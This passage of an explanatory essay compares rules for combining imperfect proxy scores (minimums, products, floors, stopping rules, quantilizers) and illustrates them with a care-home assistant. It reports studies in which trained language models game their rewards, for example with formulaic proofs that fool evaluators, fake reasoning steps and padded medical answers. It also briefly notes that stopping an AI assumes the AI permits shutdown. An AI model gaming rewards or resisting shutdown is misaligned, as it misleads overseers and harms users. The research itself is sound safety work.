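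This is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. The study covers one task and one small model, which got only about 3 percent of its answers right. It searched only 32 candidates, and the top rules beat the mean by one problem. But Kohli reports a similar result for voting. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of their error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on one dataset and did worse than a simple majority on another.

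In a separate comparison, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges together were worth about 1.5 judges. Averaging all four instead of using one reduced overstatement by 33 percent for one answer-writing model and 46 percent for another. It improved the choice of answer less, reducing the chosen answer's shortfall from the best candidate by 10 and 16 percent.

An average can fail completely when training runs longer. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it when an evaluator model judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose above 90 percent but eventually collapsed while the reward kept increasing. They then combined four evaluators, including the model itself, by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that each assigned to "Yes". This ranks answers in the same order as the product of the probabilities,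 so one very sceptical evaluator lowers an answer's score more than it would in a plain mean. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer in 1 percent of cases largely prevented the collapse. These results fit Afrin and Shihab's proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

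The variance formula doesn't account for this danger because it treats errors as random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers and concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one of the studies, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. A care home might likewise find that its mood measure has a small error variance because few of the plans it has tried involve sedation.

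### Compensation in the care home

In the care-home example, ordinary good care (A) has a total score of 18, sedating entertainment (B) has 19, and the strict improvement programme (C) has 15. An assistant that maximizes the sum or the average therefore chooses B, as it would if it maximized mood alone, and welfare is again 3 instead of 6.

Averaging reduces the error but doesn't change the assistant's choice. The mood score for B is 7 points too high, whereas the average of the three scores is only 3.3 points too high. Compared with A, B scores 4 points lower on goods, 4 higher on mood and 1 higher on requests. The goods score for B is almost exactly right, but the other two scores outweigh it.

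Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, a European Commission report on indices used to rank countries, calculate how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. In a weighted sum, a gain of w_j/w_r points on measure r offsets a loss of one point on measure j, where w_j and w_r are the measures' weights. This rate stays the same however low the score on j has fallen. Munda and Nardo point out that economic growth could therefore make up for any amount of environmental destruction in a sustainability index. In the care home, a large enough improvement in a resident's mood could make up for her losing all contact with her family.

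Compensation suits a pluralist theory of well-being better than joint necessity does. Choosing B is still a mistake on either view, because the extra mood points that offset the loss of goods are mostly measurement error. Compensation lets an error on one measure offset a real loss on another, and an optimizer will favor whichever measure is easiest to raise.

### Changing the weights

An obvious remedy is to give goods more weight. If mood and requests have equal weights, the assistant chooses A when goods receive between 38.5 and 46.7 percent of the total weight, B when they receive less, and C when they receive more. With weights of 30, 30 and 40 percent, for example, A scores 6.0, B scores 5.9 and C scores 5.5. The credences in the earlier example gave goods half the weight, so the average of the raw scores favoured C.

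So reweighting can solve the problem for these three plans. But we could find the right range of weights only because we know each plan's true welfare in this example, and the solution may fail if the assistant searches for longer. Suppose it finds a version of B in which residents choose their own programmes, which raises the requests score from 7 to 8 and changes nothing else. With the new weights, this plan scores 6.2 and beats A. Each lost point of goods now lowers the total by more, but the assistant can still compensate with gains on other measures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such compensation in a medical model trained on a weighted checklist, where changing the weights did not stop it.

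It is also hard to say what the weights should represent. Munda and Nardo show that weights in a sum are exchange rates, which set how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another, although designers often give the largest weight to the most important measure. These rates depend on the units, as with enjoyment and worth, and rescaling every measure to a common range does not remove that dependence.

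Munda and Nardo recommend that anyone who wants weights to express importance use a rule that selects an option if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote among the measures. Such rules ignore the size of each advantage, so a huge gain on one measure counts no more than a small one. But they would not fix the problem in the care home example. With one vote per measure, B wins because it beats both A and C on mood and requests.

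Some good plans cannot win under any fixed weights. Suppose the assistant measures only mood and goods, and plan A scores 6 and 6, B scores 10 and 2, and C scores 2 and 10. With equal weights, all three tie at 6, and with any other weights either B or C wins. If A scored 5.9 on both measures, it would lose under any weights, even though it is the only balanced plan. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the general result. If we plot the scores of all plans that cannot be improved on one measure without a loss on another, they form a curve. A sum with fixed weights can select plans where the curve bulges outward, but never those where it bends inward. The paper proposes varying the weights during training to reach such plans, but a designer who wants the assistant to choose A reliably may do better to replace the sum with a rule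 that limits how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another.

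## Minimums, products and all-must-pass rules

The simplest way to stop a high score from making up for a low one is to judge each plan by its lowest score. In the care home example, ordinary good care (A) scores 6, because all three of its measures are 6. Sedating entertainment (B) and the strict improvement programme (C) both score 2, B because of its rating for goods and C because of its rating for mood. An assistant that maximizes the minimum chooses A, the best of the three plans.

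Under an average, an extra point of mood adds a third of a point to a plan's score, however cheerful the residents already seem, but under a minimum it adds nothing unless mood is the lowest measure. The version of B in which residents choose their own programmes, which beat A under the reweighted average, still scores 2 under the minimum. For B to overtake A, the assistant would have to raise B's goods score from 2 to above 6, either by improving the residents' lives or by finding something that raises the goods index without making their lives better.

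Using the minimum also guarantees that a plan's score is never higher than its true welfare, as long as every plan has at least one measure that does not overrate it. This measure can differ from plan to plan. In the example, it is goods for B, and mood or requests for C. Once the assistant has found A, it will switch only to a plan that scores more than 6, and such a plan must really be worth more than 6. A longer search can raise this floor but can't lower it.

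### Softer versions of the minimum

Several other rules give the lowest score extra influence without ignoring the rest. Two of them, the product and its cube root, the geometric mean, rank plans in the same order. A soft minimum of the three scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ is

$$-T\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i e^{-x_i/T}\Big),$$

where the "temperature" T sets how soft it is. As T approaches zero the result becomes the minimum, and as T grows it becomes the average. The log-sigmoid sum compares each score with a reference value r that represents a good score on that measure:

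$$\sum_i \log\sigma(x_i-r_i),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The table gives each rule's scores for the three plans, and the rate at which B's score rises with each measure. The soft minimum uses T = 1, and the log-sigmoid sum uses a reference of 6 for every measure.

| Rule | A | B | C | B's gain per point of mood | per point of requests | per point of goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
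| Average | 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 216 | 140 | 60 | 14 | 20 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 6 | 5.19 | 3.91 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Soft minimum | 6 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −2.08 | −4.35 | −7.08 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

Every rule except the average chooses A, and under each of these rules B gains most from a higher goods score. The rules differ in how far high scores can make up for low ones. With the product, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Because scores stop at 10, no plan with a goods score of 2 can reach A's 216, but a plan that scored 10, 10 and 2.2 would beat A with 220. With the soft minimum, B overtakes A once T exceeds about 17.

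OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that is the product of two ratings, each from 0 to 1. One reward model rates an answer's safety and another rates its helpfulness (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). An answer that seriously violates the safety policy has a safety rating of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a high reward if it offers useful alternatives that support the user's underlying goals and well-being. Models trained this way were more helpful than similar models that OpenAI had trained to refuse unsafe requests, and they were safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. But the two groups differed in more than the combination rule, so the comparison doesn't show that a product works better than a sum.

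Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared their rule, the log-sigmoid sum, with a weighted sum. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and the difference between two answers' scores estimates the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good on a measure if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. The log-sigmoid of the answer's score minus the reference answer's score is then the log-probability that the answer is good on that measure. If the judgements on different measures are independent, adding these log-probabilities gives the log-probability that the answer is good on all of them.

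In their example, one answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each of two measures, while another has a 45 percent chance on one and a 99 percent chance on the other. The raw scores of the two answers have the same sum, because going from 45 to 90 percent changes the log-odds by as much as going from 90 to 99. But the first answer has an 81 percent chance of being good on both measures, and the second only about 45 percent, so the log-sigmoid sum is higher for the balanced answer.

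Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be helpful and harmless, and compared their rule with the best of nine weighted sums. Their rule produced more answers that beat the original model's median on both measures. It did better even under light optimization, which they attribute to the fact that it requires balance. Its advantage grew under heavier optimization, when performance under the weighted sum declined.

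The rule depends on well-chosen references. The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line below the reference and soon flattens above it. If the references are too high, all the scores fall on the straight part and the rule works like a plain sum again. If they are too low, the system has little reason to improve answers that are still poor. Lowering the reference for one measure also makes the system concentrate on the others, so references act partly as weights. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also recommends transforming scores before adding them, because a plain sum can hide a very low score and keeps rewarding gains on measures that are already high enough.

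### When a minimum helps

The distribution of the proxies' errors determines whether a minimum guards against overrated plans much better than an average. Suppose three proxies estimate the same quantity with independent errors. Each error is usually close to zero but exceeds a large number t with probability t⁻². A single proxy then has a 10⁻², or 1 percent, chance of an error above 10.

The average is more than 10 too high only if the three errors add up to more than 30. A sum that large usually comes from one extreme error, so its probability is roughly the chance that one of the three exceeds 30, which is 3 × 30⁻², or about 0.3 percent. The minimum is more than 10 too high only if all three errors exceed 10, which has a probability of (10⁻²)³, or one in a million. In a search of 10,000 plans, we would expect a single proxy to overrate about 100 by more than 10 and the average to overrate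 about 33, while the minimum would probably overrate none.

The minimum's advantage matters much less when errors are normally distributed. One such error has about a 0.13 percent chance of exceeding three standard deviations. For three independent errors, the chance that their average exceeds the same level is about one in ten million, and the chance that their minimum does is about two in a billion. The minimum is still safer, but averaging already makes large errors very rare. This may partly explain why Afrin and Shihab found no clear difference between the two rules, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, as normal errors do.

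Even with independent errors, a minimum does not always prevent what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, where the very highest scorers are no better on average than unselected options. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as every power law does. In the example above, the error of the minimum exceeds t with probability t⁻⁶, which is much smaller than t⁻² but still heavy-tailed. If the true value of plans is normally distributed, the very highest scores still come more often from large errors than from high true value, so catastrophic Goodhart still occurs. If true value also has a power-law tail, such as t⁻⁴, the minimum does prevent it, because high true values are then more common than large errors. The average doesn't prevent it in either case, since averaging divides the chance of a large error by three but leaves it proportional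 to t⁻².

Kwa and colleagues also show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the original system. Giving a rare, wildly overrated answer slightly more often barely changes the KL divergence but can raise the average score without limit. A score with an upper bound, such as the log-sigmoid sum, prevents this. But capping a score is a mistake when large values are real. Their example is a trading system that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers capped its reward.

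A proxy's errors can also depend on an option's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that rates the best and worst options perfectly and has normally distributed errors only on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of true value, yet the options with the highest scores are nearly all mediocre, because only their scores can include a large positive error. Taking the minimum of three such proxies would not fix this in their example, even if the errors were independent.

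### The floor set by shared error

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the three errors being independent. Suppose instead that half the errors are shared, so that 0.5 percent of the time all three proxies overrate the same plan by more than 10. The minimum is then this far off at least 0.5 percent of the time, which is 5,000 times the earlier figure. If each proxy also has a 0.5 percent chance of making such an error on its own, the average is this far off about 0.67 percent of the time, so the minimum is hardly better. A search of 1,000 plans would turn up, on average, about five that the minimum overrates by more than 10.

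Comparing the proxies two at a time is not enough to find the floor. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that how often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often the whole group does. Suppose each of three proxies overrates 1 percent of plans, and each pair overrates the same plan 0.5 percent of the time. All three might overrate the same 0.5 percent of plans, with each making separate mistakes on another 0.5 percent. Or exactly two of the three might overrate 1.5 percent of plans, 0.5 percent for each pair. The minimum fails 0.5 percent of the time in the first case and never in the second, although the pairwise correlations are identical.

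A designer who plans to use a minimum therefore needs to know how often all the measures are wrong at once. The nine AI judges that Kohli studied were all wrong on 5.1 percent of the items.

### Early tests of the minimum

Taking the minimum was a promising defence in early experiments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' rise-then-fall experiment with panels of five reward models. The models in each panel shared the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25 percent of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters.

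When best-of-n sampling chose among up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under the minimum, but it declined under the average when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single reward model, panels improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the minimum reduced the decline but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

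The minimum worked surprisingly well given how little the reward models differed. One reason may be that a gold reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The experiment could therefore detect the proxies' errors in predicting the gold model's scores, but not errors in the gold model itself as a measure of what people want. Later comparisons, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues, were less favourable to the minimum.

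The minimum has been more clearly useful for combining the scores of successive steps in an answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward model that rated each reasoning step. When they summed the ratings, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write steps that resembled thinking, which the reward model rated highly, without going on to solve the problem. When the researchers instead gave each answer the rating of its worst step, training worked about as well as with rewards for verified correct answers and took only 30 percent as many training steps.

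The minimum did not end the gaming in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues also observed answers with only one step or none. A minimum over steps can encourage this, because another step can lower an answer's score but never raise it. An assistant that judged each day in the care home by its worst activity would have a similar reason to schedule fewer activities. Adding rewards for verified answers on a tenth of the problems reduced the gaming further and produced the best model in the study.

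### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests what happens when only the rule for combining verdicts on separate criteria into a reward changes. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer medical questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a rubric, a checklist that usually had 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria the answer met.

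They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how well answers meet detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is how well answers meet separate criteria about whether they get the main decision right for the particular person. Physicians wrote these criteria, which were kept out of training. For example, an answer should state an emergency referral clearly and not bury it in text. A different AI judge scored both measures.

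Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 percent of decided comparisons and the other in 94 percent.

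The researchers could detect the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed it. A model could therefore gain more reward by mentioning extra items than it lost by leaving out the most important advice.

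The researchers next sorted the same criteria into two to five groups, without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all its criteria. If the chances of meeting different criteria are independent, improving the chance of meeting one criterion now raises the expected reward by

$$\frac{\text{weight of its group}}{\text{total weight}}\times\prod_{\text{others in the group}}p_j,$$

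where p_j is the chance of meeting each other criterion in the group. Take a group of four criteria. If the model meets each of the other three half the time, a sure improvement in the fourth earns an eighth of the group's weight on average. If it meets each of them 90 percent of the time, the improvement earns 73 percent. Naming an extra item in an otherwise poor answer is now worth little, and in the editing test it no longer raised the reward.

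| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-must-pass groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Full method: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
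| One all-must-pass group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. In the full method, an AI model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels all credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 45.8 with the full method and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

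These results are stronger evidence against adding up separate criteria than for requiring every criterion to pass. Giving four levels of credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. So did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score, which uses no explicit minimum or product.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to compensation between groups, since the full method still adds the groups' scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single group has no other scores to add and did no better. Another likely reason is that the criteria rarely penalize unrequested material, so an answer can satisfy every group and still make the important advice hard to find. When the researchers added one criterion asking that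 answers stay on the question and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 43.1 with the full method and from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum. The new criterion improved the weighted sum's result about as much as grouping had. However, it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method.

Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell less in science and everyday dialogue than in medicine, and it rose in creative and practical writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered only a small part of the loss. The findings rely on AI judges, but the main medical judge agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other.

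### Scales, bad instruments and sparse rewards

Taking the minimum of several measures requires them to share a scale. Suppose the care home reports mood in units four times as large, so that every mood score is divided by 4. The lowest scores are now 1.5 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C, so the assistant chooses sedation, even though nothing about the residents or the accuracy of the measures has changed.

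The product avoids this problem, as it did with enjoyment and worth, but it depends on where each scale's zero is set. If the goods index ran from 3 to 13 instead of from 0 to 10, A's product would be 6 × 6 × 9 = 324 and B's would be 10 × 7 × 5 = 350, so B would win. A product makes sense only if zero on each measure is a level that no score on the other measures could make up for.

Afrin and Shihab use data kept separate from the search to normalize their judges' scores, much as MacAskill and colleagues normalize theories. Normalizing the care-home scores this way leaves A with the highest minimum, whether or not the list includes neglect. But giving the measures equal spreads does not show that a low score on one is as bad for residents as an equally low score on another. Showing that requires comparing the measures with evidence about how people's lives are going.

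The least accurate measure can also determine the decision. If a faulty wristband gives every plan a mood score of 0, all the plans tie and the other two measures can't affect the choice. A less obvious fault can do more harm. If a seaside trip is worth 9 but the wristband registers excitement as distress and rates it 5, the trip's minimum is 5, and it loses to ordinary care even if the other two measures rate it 9. The assistant would have chosen the trip if it had averaged the three scores.

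With ordinary noise, the minimum is also a less accurate guide to typical plans than the average. If three proxies have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the error of their average has a variance of 0.33 and the error of their minimum has a variance of 0.56. But the minimum is much better at excluding plans that a single heavy-tailed proxy greatly overrates. A designer has to decide which kind of mistake matters more, and the rare, extreme mistakes matter more as the search gets longer.

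A minimum also gives no credit for improvements in any measure but the lowest. A plan that scores 10, 10 and 6 ranks no higher than one that scores 6 on everything. The designer could use the average to break ties, but a plan that scored 6.1 on everything would still beat the first plan. This is reasonable if the measures are three readings of the same thing and the high ones may be mistaken. It is much harder to accept if they measure separate goods, because a tiny gain in one would outweigh large gains in the others.

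Finally, strict rules can leave a system with little to learn from. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 1.2 percent of its answers meet all 20. If training compares eight answers to the same question, all eight fail about 91 percent of the time, and the comparison then doesn't show which was closest to passing. If the criteria are instead scored in groups of five, an answer passes each group about 33 percent of the time, and the eight answers rarely all get the same score.

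*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this problem in practice. With one all-must-pass group for the whole rubric, every answer received the same reward in 63 to 66 percent of the sets compared in training, and coverage ended lower than with several groups. Several groups, or partial credit within each group, give the model more to learn from but also let it earn reward for answers that fail an important criterion.

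## Thresholds and limits on how hard to optimize

An assistant that maximizes the minimum still searches for the highest score it can find. A designer could instead set a threshold for what is good enough and have the assistant accept any option that meets it. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s. AI researchers now use the word for several designs that behave differently under optimization pressure.

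### Three designs called satisficing

The design closest to Simon's idea sets a floor for every measure and accepts any plan that meets every floor. With floors of 5, the care-home assistant accepts ordinary good care (A), which scores 6 on everything. It rejects sedating entertainment (B), which scores 2 for goods, and the strict improvement programme (C), which scores 2 for mood and 3 for requests. All three plans would pass with floors of 2, and none would pass with floors of 7. The measures don't need a common scale, because each floor can be in its own measure's units.

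Another design maximizes one measure subject to floors on the others. The assistant again chooses A, whichever measure it maximizes. If it maximizes goods, for example, it chooses A because A has more goods, although B meets the floors on mood and requests.

A designer can also limit the search. Suppose the assistant looks only at mood, considers plans one at a time and stops at the first that scores at least 5. It will choose A or B, whichever comes up first. If plans come up in random order, it chooses B half the time. If it takes its ideas from care staff, who suggest A ninety times as often as B, it chooses B about once in 91 times. Most of the protection then comes from the staff's habits rather than the minimum score.

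The designs lead to different choices when the assistant finds new plans. Suppose it fills B's screens with documentaries that the goods index counts as learning. This raises the goods score from 2 to 5 but leaves the residents just as sedated. The new plan meets every floor and has a mood score of 10, so an assistant that maximizes mood subject to floors will choose it. An assistant that maximizes the minimum would still prefer A, because A's lowest score is 6 and the new plan's is 5, so in this case the floors are easier to game than the minimum.

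Simon's kind of satisficer would accept either plan, which is also a weakness. A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the assistant chooses, so something else will. If the assistant breaks ties by cost, it will choose the cheapest plan that meets the thresholds. That favors documentaries, which need fewer staff than ordinary care.

Maximizing one measure subject to floors on the others also tends to push those others down to their floors when resources are limited. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, an optimizer that maximizes happiness with a floor of 2 on beauty produces exactly 2 units of beauty and 4 of happiness. The total is 6, compared with 4.25 without the floor and a best possible total of about 6.6, but this improvement is possible only because someone can now measure beauty.

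### Holding each measure near its useful range

Setting a floor for a score assumes that very high scores are harmless. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a substitute for human ratings, they used the average of several other metrics of the text's quality and variety.

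They first trained models on one reward at a time. Quality rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and they called the reward level at the peak the proxy point. They then plotted quality against both rewards and fitted a surface to the results. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. They attribute this to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. A designer therefore can't find the useful range of each measure separately and then combine them.

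Finally, they trained models to stay as close as possible to the original model, measured by KL divergence, while holding each reward at its proxy point. During training, a reward's weight rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while it is above. If necessary, the weight becomes negative, which penalizes the model for scoring too high.

This method beat ordinary training with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version with floors, which let the rewards rise past their proxy points, did slightly worse, possibly because its intent score kept climbing. When Moskovitz and colleagues set the targets 10 percent too low, quality levelled off early, and when they set them 10 percent too high, the model optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful. Targets that allowed for the correlation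 between the rewards worked better than targets set for each reward separately.

A target for mood could keep the care-home assistant from choosing B even without a goods index. Suppose past checks show that residents' welfare rises with their mood score up to about 7 and then falls, because the highest scores come from sedation. An assistant that aims for 7 prefers A, at 6, to B, at 10. But to find that target, someone has to assess the residents' welfare in another way. Moskovitz and colleagues accept that their method needs at least some access to the true measure. They limit the work involved by adjusting the targets within a single training run, using occasional checks. Their evidence comes from one small model, one task and two rewards, and the metrics they used in place of human ratings are also proxies.

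### Floors in newer systems

Later work applies floors while a model is writing its answer, so that users can change them without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, subject to floors on others, such as harmlessness. To find a sensible floor, the researchers scored a language model's answers with a harmlessness reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, though a long search for the most helpful answer may still select one of the others. In a test with a floor on harmlessness, GPT-4 compared answers for helpfulness, and the method's win-or-tie rate was 22.3 percent better than the leading method for combining several rewards.

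The floors in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* apply to expected scores, so a mix of plans can meet them even if the individual plans do not. If the care-home assistant alternates between sedation and the strict programme, its average scores are 6 for mood, 5 for requests and 6 for goods. This schedule meets every floor of 5, although neither plan does so alone, and the residents' average welfare is 3.5. If the assistant maximizes average mood subject to these floors, the highest it can reach is 7. It can do this with ordinary care on three days out of four and sedation on the fourth, for an average welfare of 5.25, or with sedation on five days out of eight and the strict programme on the other three, for an average welfare of about 3.4. The rule ranks these two schedules equally, whereas applying the floors to each day would exclude both.

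Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply floors to every answer. They train a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that separate essential criteria from additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Extra detail therefore can't make up for a wrong answer, but it still raises the reward once the essentials are met.

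The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. It reached 77.7 to 78.2 with the gated rubrics, depending on the training data, and 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward depended only on the final answer. The two methods differ in several ways, so the gate may not be responsible for the gain.

Yu and colleagues also tested how easily bad answers get past the gate by giving their grading model 1,000 deliberately bad ones. Its verdicts on ordinary answers were 95 percent accurate, but it gave undeserved credit to 18.0 percent of answers written to exploit its weaknesses and 11.5 percent of answers that never stated a final answer. In the standard set-up, the grader extracts a value from the answer where it can, and a program checks that value. Without the program, the two error rates rose to 21.2 and 15.1 percent. A gate increases what the model in training can gain from each error, since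 one false pass on an essential criterion can unlock the reward for everything else.

### Stopping before the proxy misleads

When nobody knows where a measure stops being useful, a designer can look for signs during training. Karwowski and colleagues derive one such sign from a geometric explanation of why proxies fail. They describe a policy, which is a way of choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided, many-dimensional solid. A reward function corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction in which reward rises fastest.

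If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises at first, because training starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's arrow. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's arrow, so a decline becomes more likely the longer training continues. The faces represent limits on what is possible. For example, a care home with idle hours can raise mood and goods together, but once the day is full, more entertainment means less of something else.

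The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the two arrows, and let φ be the angle between the proxy's arrow and the current direction of travel. The true reward's arrow could then be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of travel. The true reward can fall only if this total exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when

$$\cos\varphi<\sin\theta.$$

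Here cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a share of the fastest gain possible. If θ is 30 degrees, the designer should stop once this share drops below half. If θ is 10 degrees, she can continue until it drops below about 17 percent.

The rule prevented a decline in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. Without the rule, only about a fifth of the experiments showed a decline, so much of this caution was unnecessary. The rule is worth using when a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. If the designer sets θ too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

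Comparing several measures helps with the choice of θ because it can show that at least one of them is off by some minimum angle, but it can't show that any of them is accurate. If the arrows for mood and goods are 60 degrees apart, at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the arrow for true welfare. If they are close together, both may still be far from it.

Neth discusses a simpler strategy, which he calls chill optimization. People let the system maximize its proxy until things get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They don't need to know the angle, but they do need to judge whether things are improving overall, which can be hard. Harm may appear slowly, as when residents who rarely leave their chairs lose strength, and a decline may have another cause, such as a winter flu outbreak. The strategy also assumes that the AI will let people switch it off.

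### Sampling from plans people would make

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the search without requiring anyone to notice a decline. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. The designer chooses a trusted distribution γ, such as the plans care staff would propose, weighted by how often they would propose them. The quantilizer ranks these plans by its own score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with probability proportional to γ.

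The probabilities of the plans it keeps add up to q, so it has to divide them by q to make them add up to 1. No plan a can therefore have a probability Q(a) greater than γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is zero or more. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the assistant drew a plan from the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows c, so it covers harms that no measure detects.

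With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the staff's own plans. Suppose the staff propose sedation once in 1,000 plans and otherwise propose ordinary care. Sedation lowers the residents' welfare by 3 points, so the expected harm of a staff plan is 0.003. A quantilizer that ranks plans by mood keeps the top ten in every thousand, one of which is sedation. It chooses sedation 10 percent of the time, so its expected harm is 0.3, exactly 100 times that of a staff plan. An assistant that maximized mood would choose sedation every time, for a harm of 3.

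But if the staff proposed sedation once in 100 plans, the top 1 percent would all be sedation, and the quantilizer would do no better than the maximizer. The designer has to set q well above the share of harmful plans that score highly, and she may not know that share.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. If the assistant draws 100 plans from the staff's distribution and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps a given plan is at most 100 times that plan's chance of appearing in a single draw. On average, the plan it keeps is at the 99.0th percentile of the staff's plans, whereas the quantilizer's choice is at the 99.5th. This fits Taylor's result, reported by MIRI, that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

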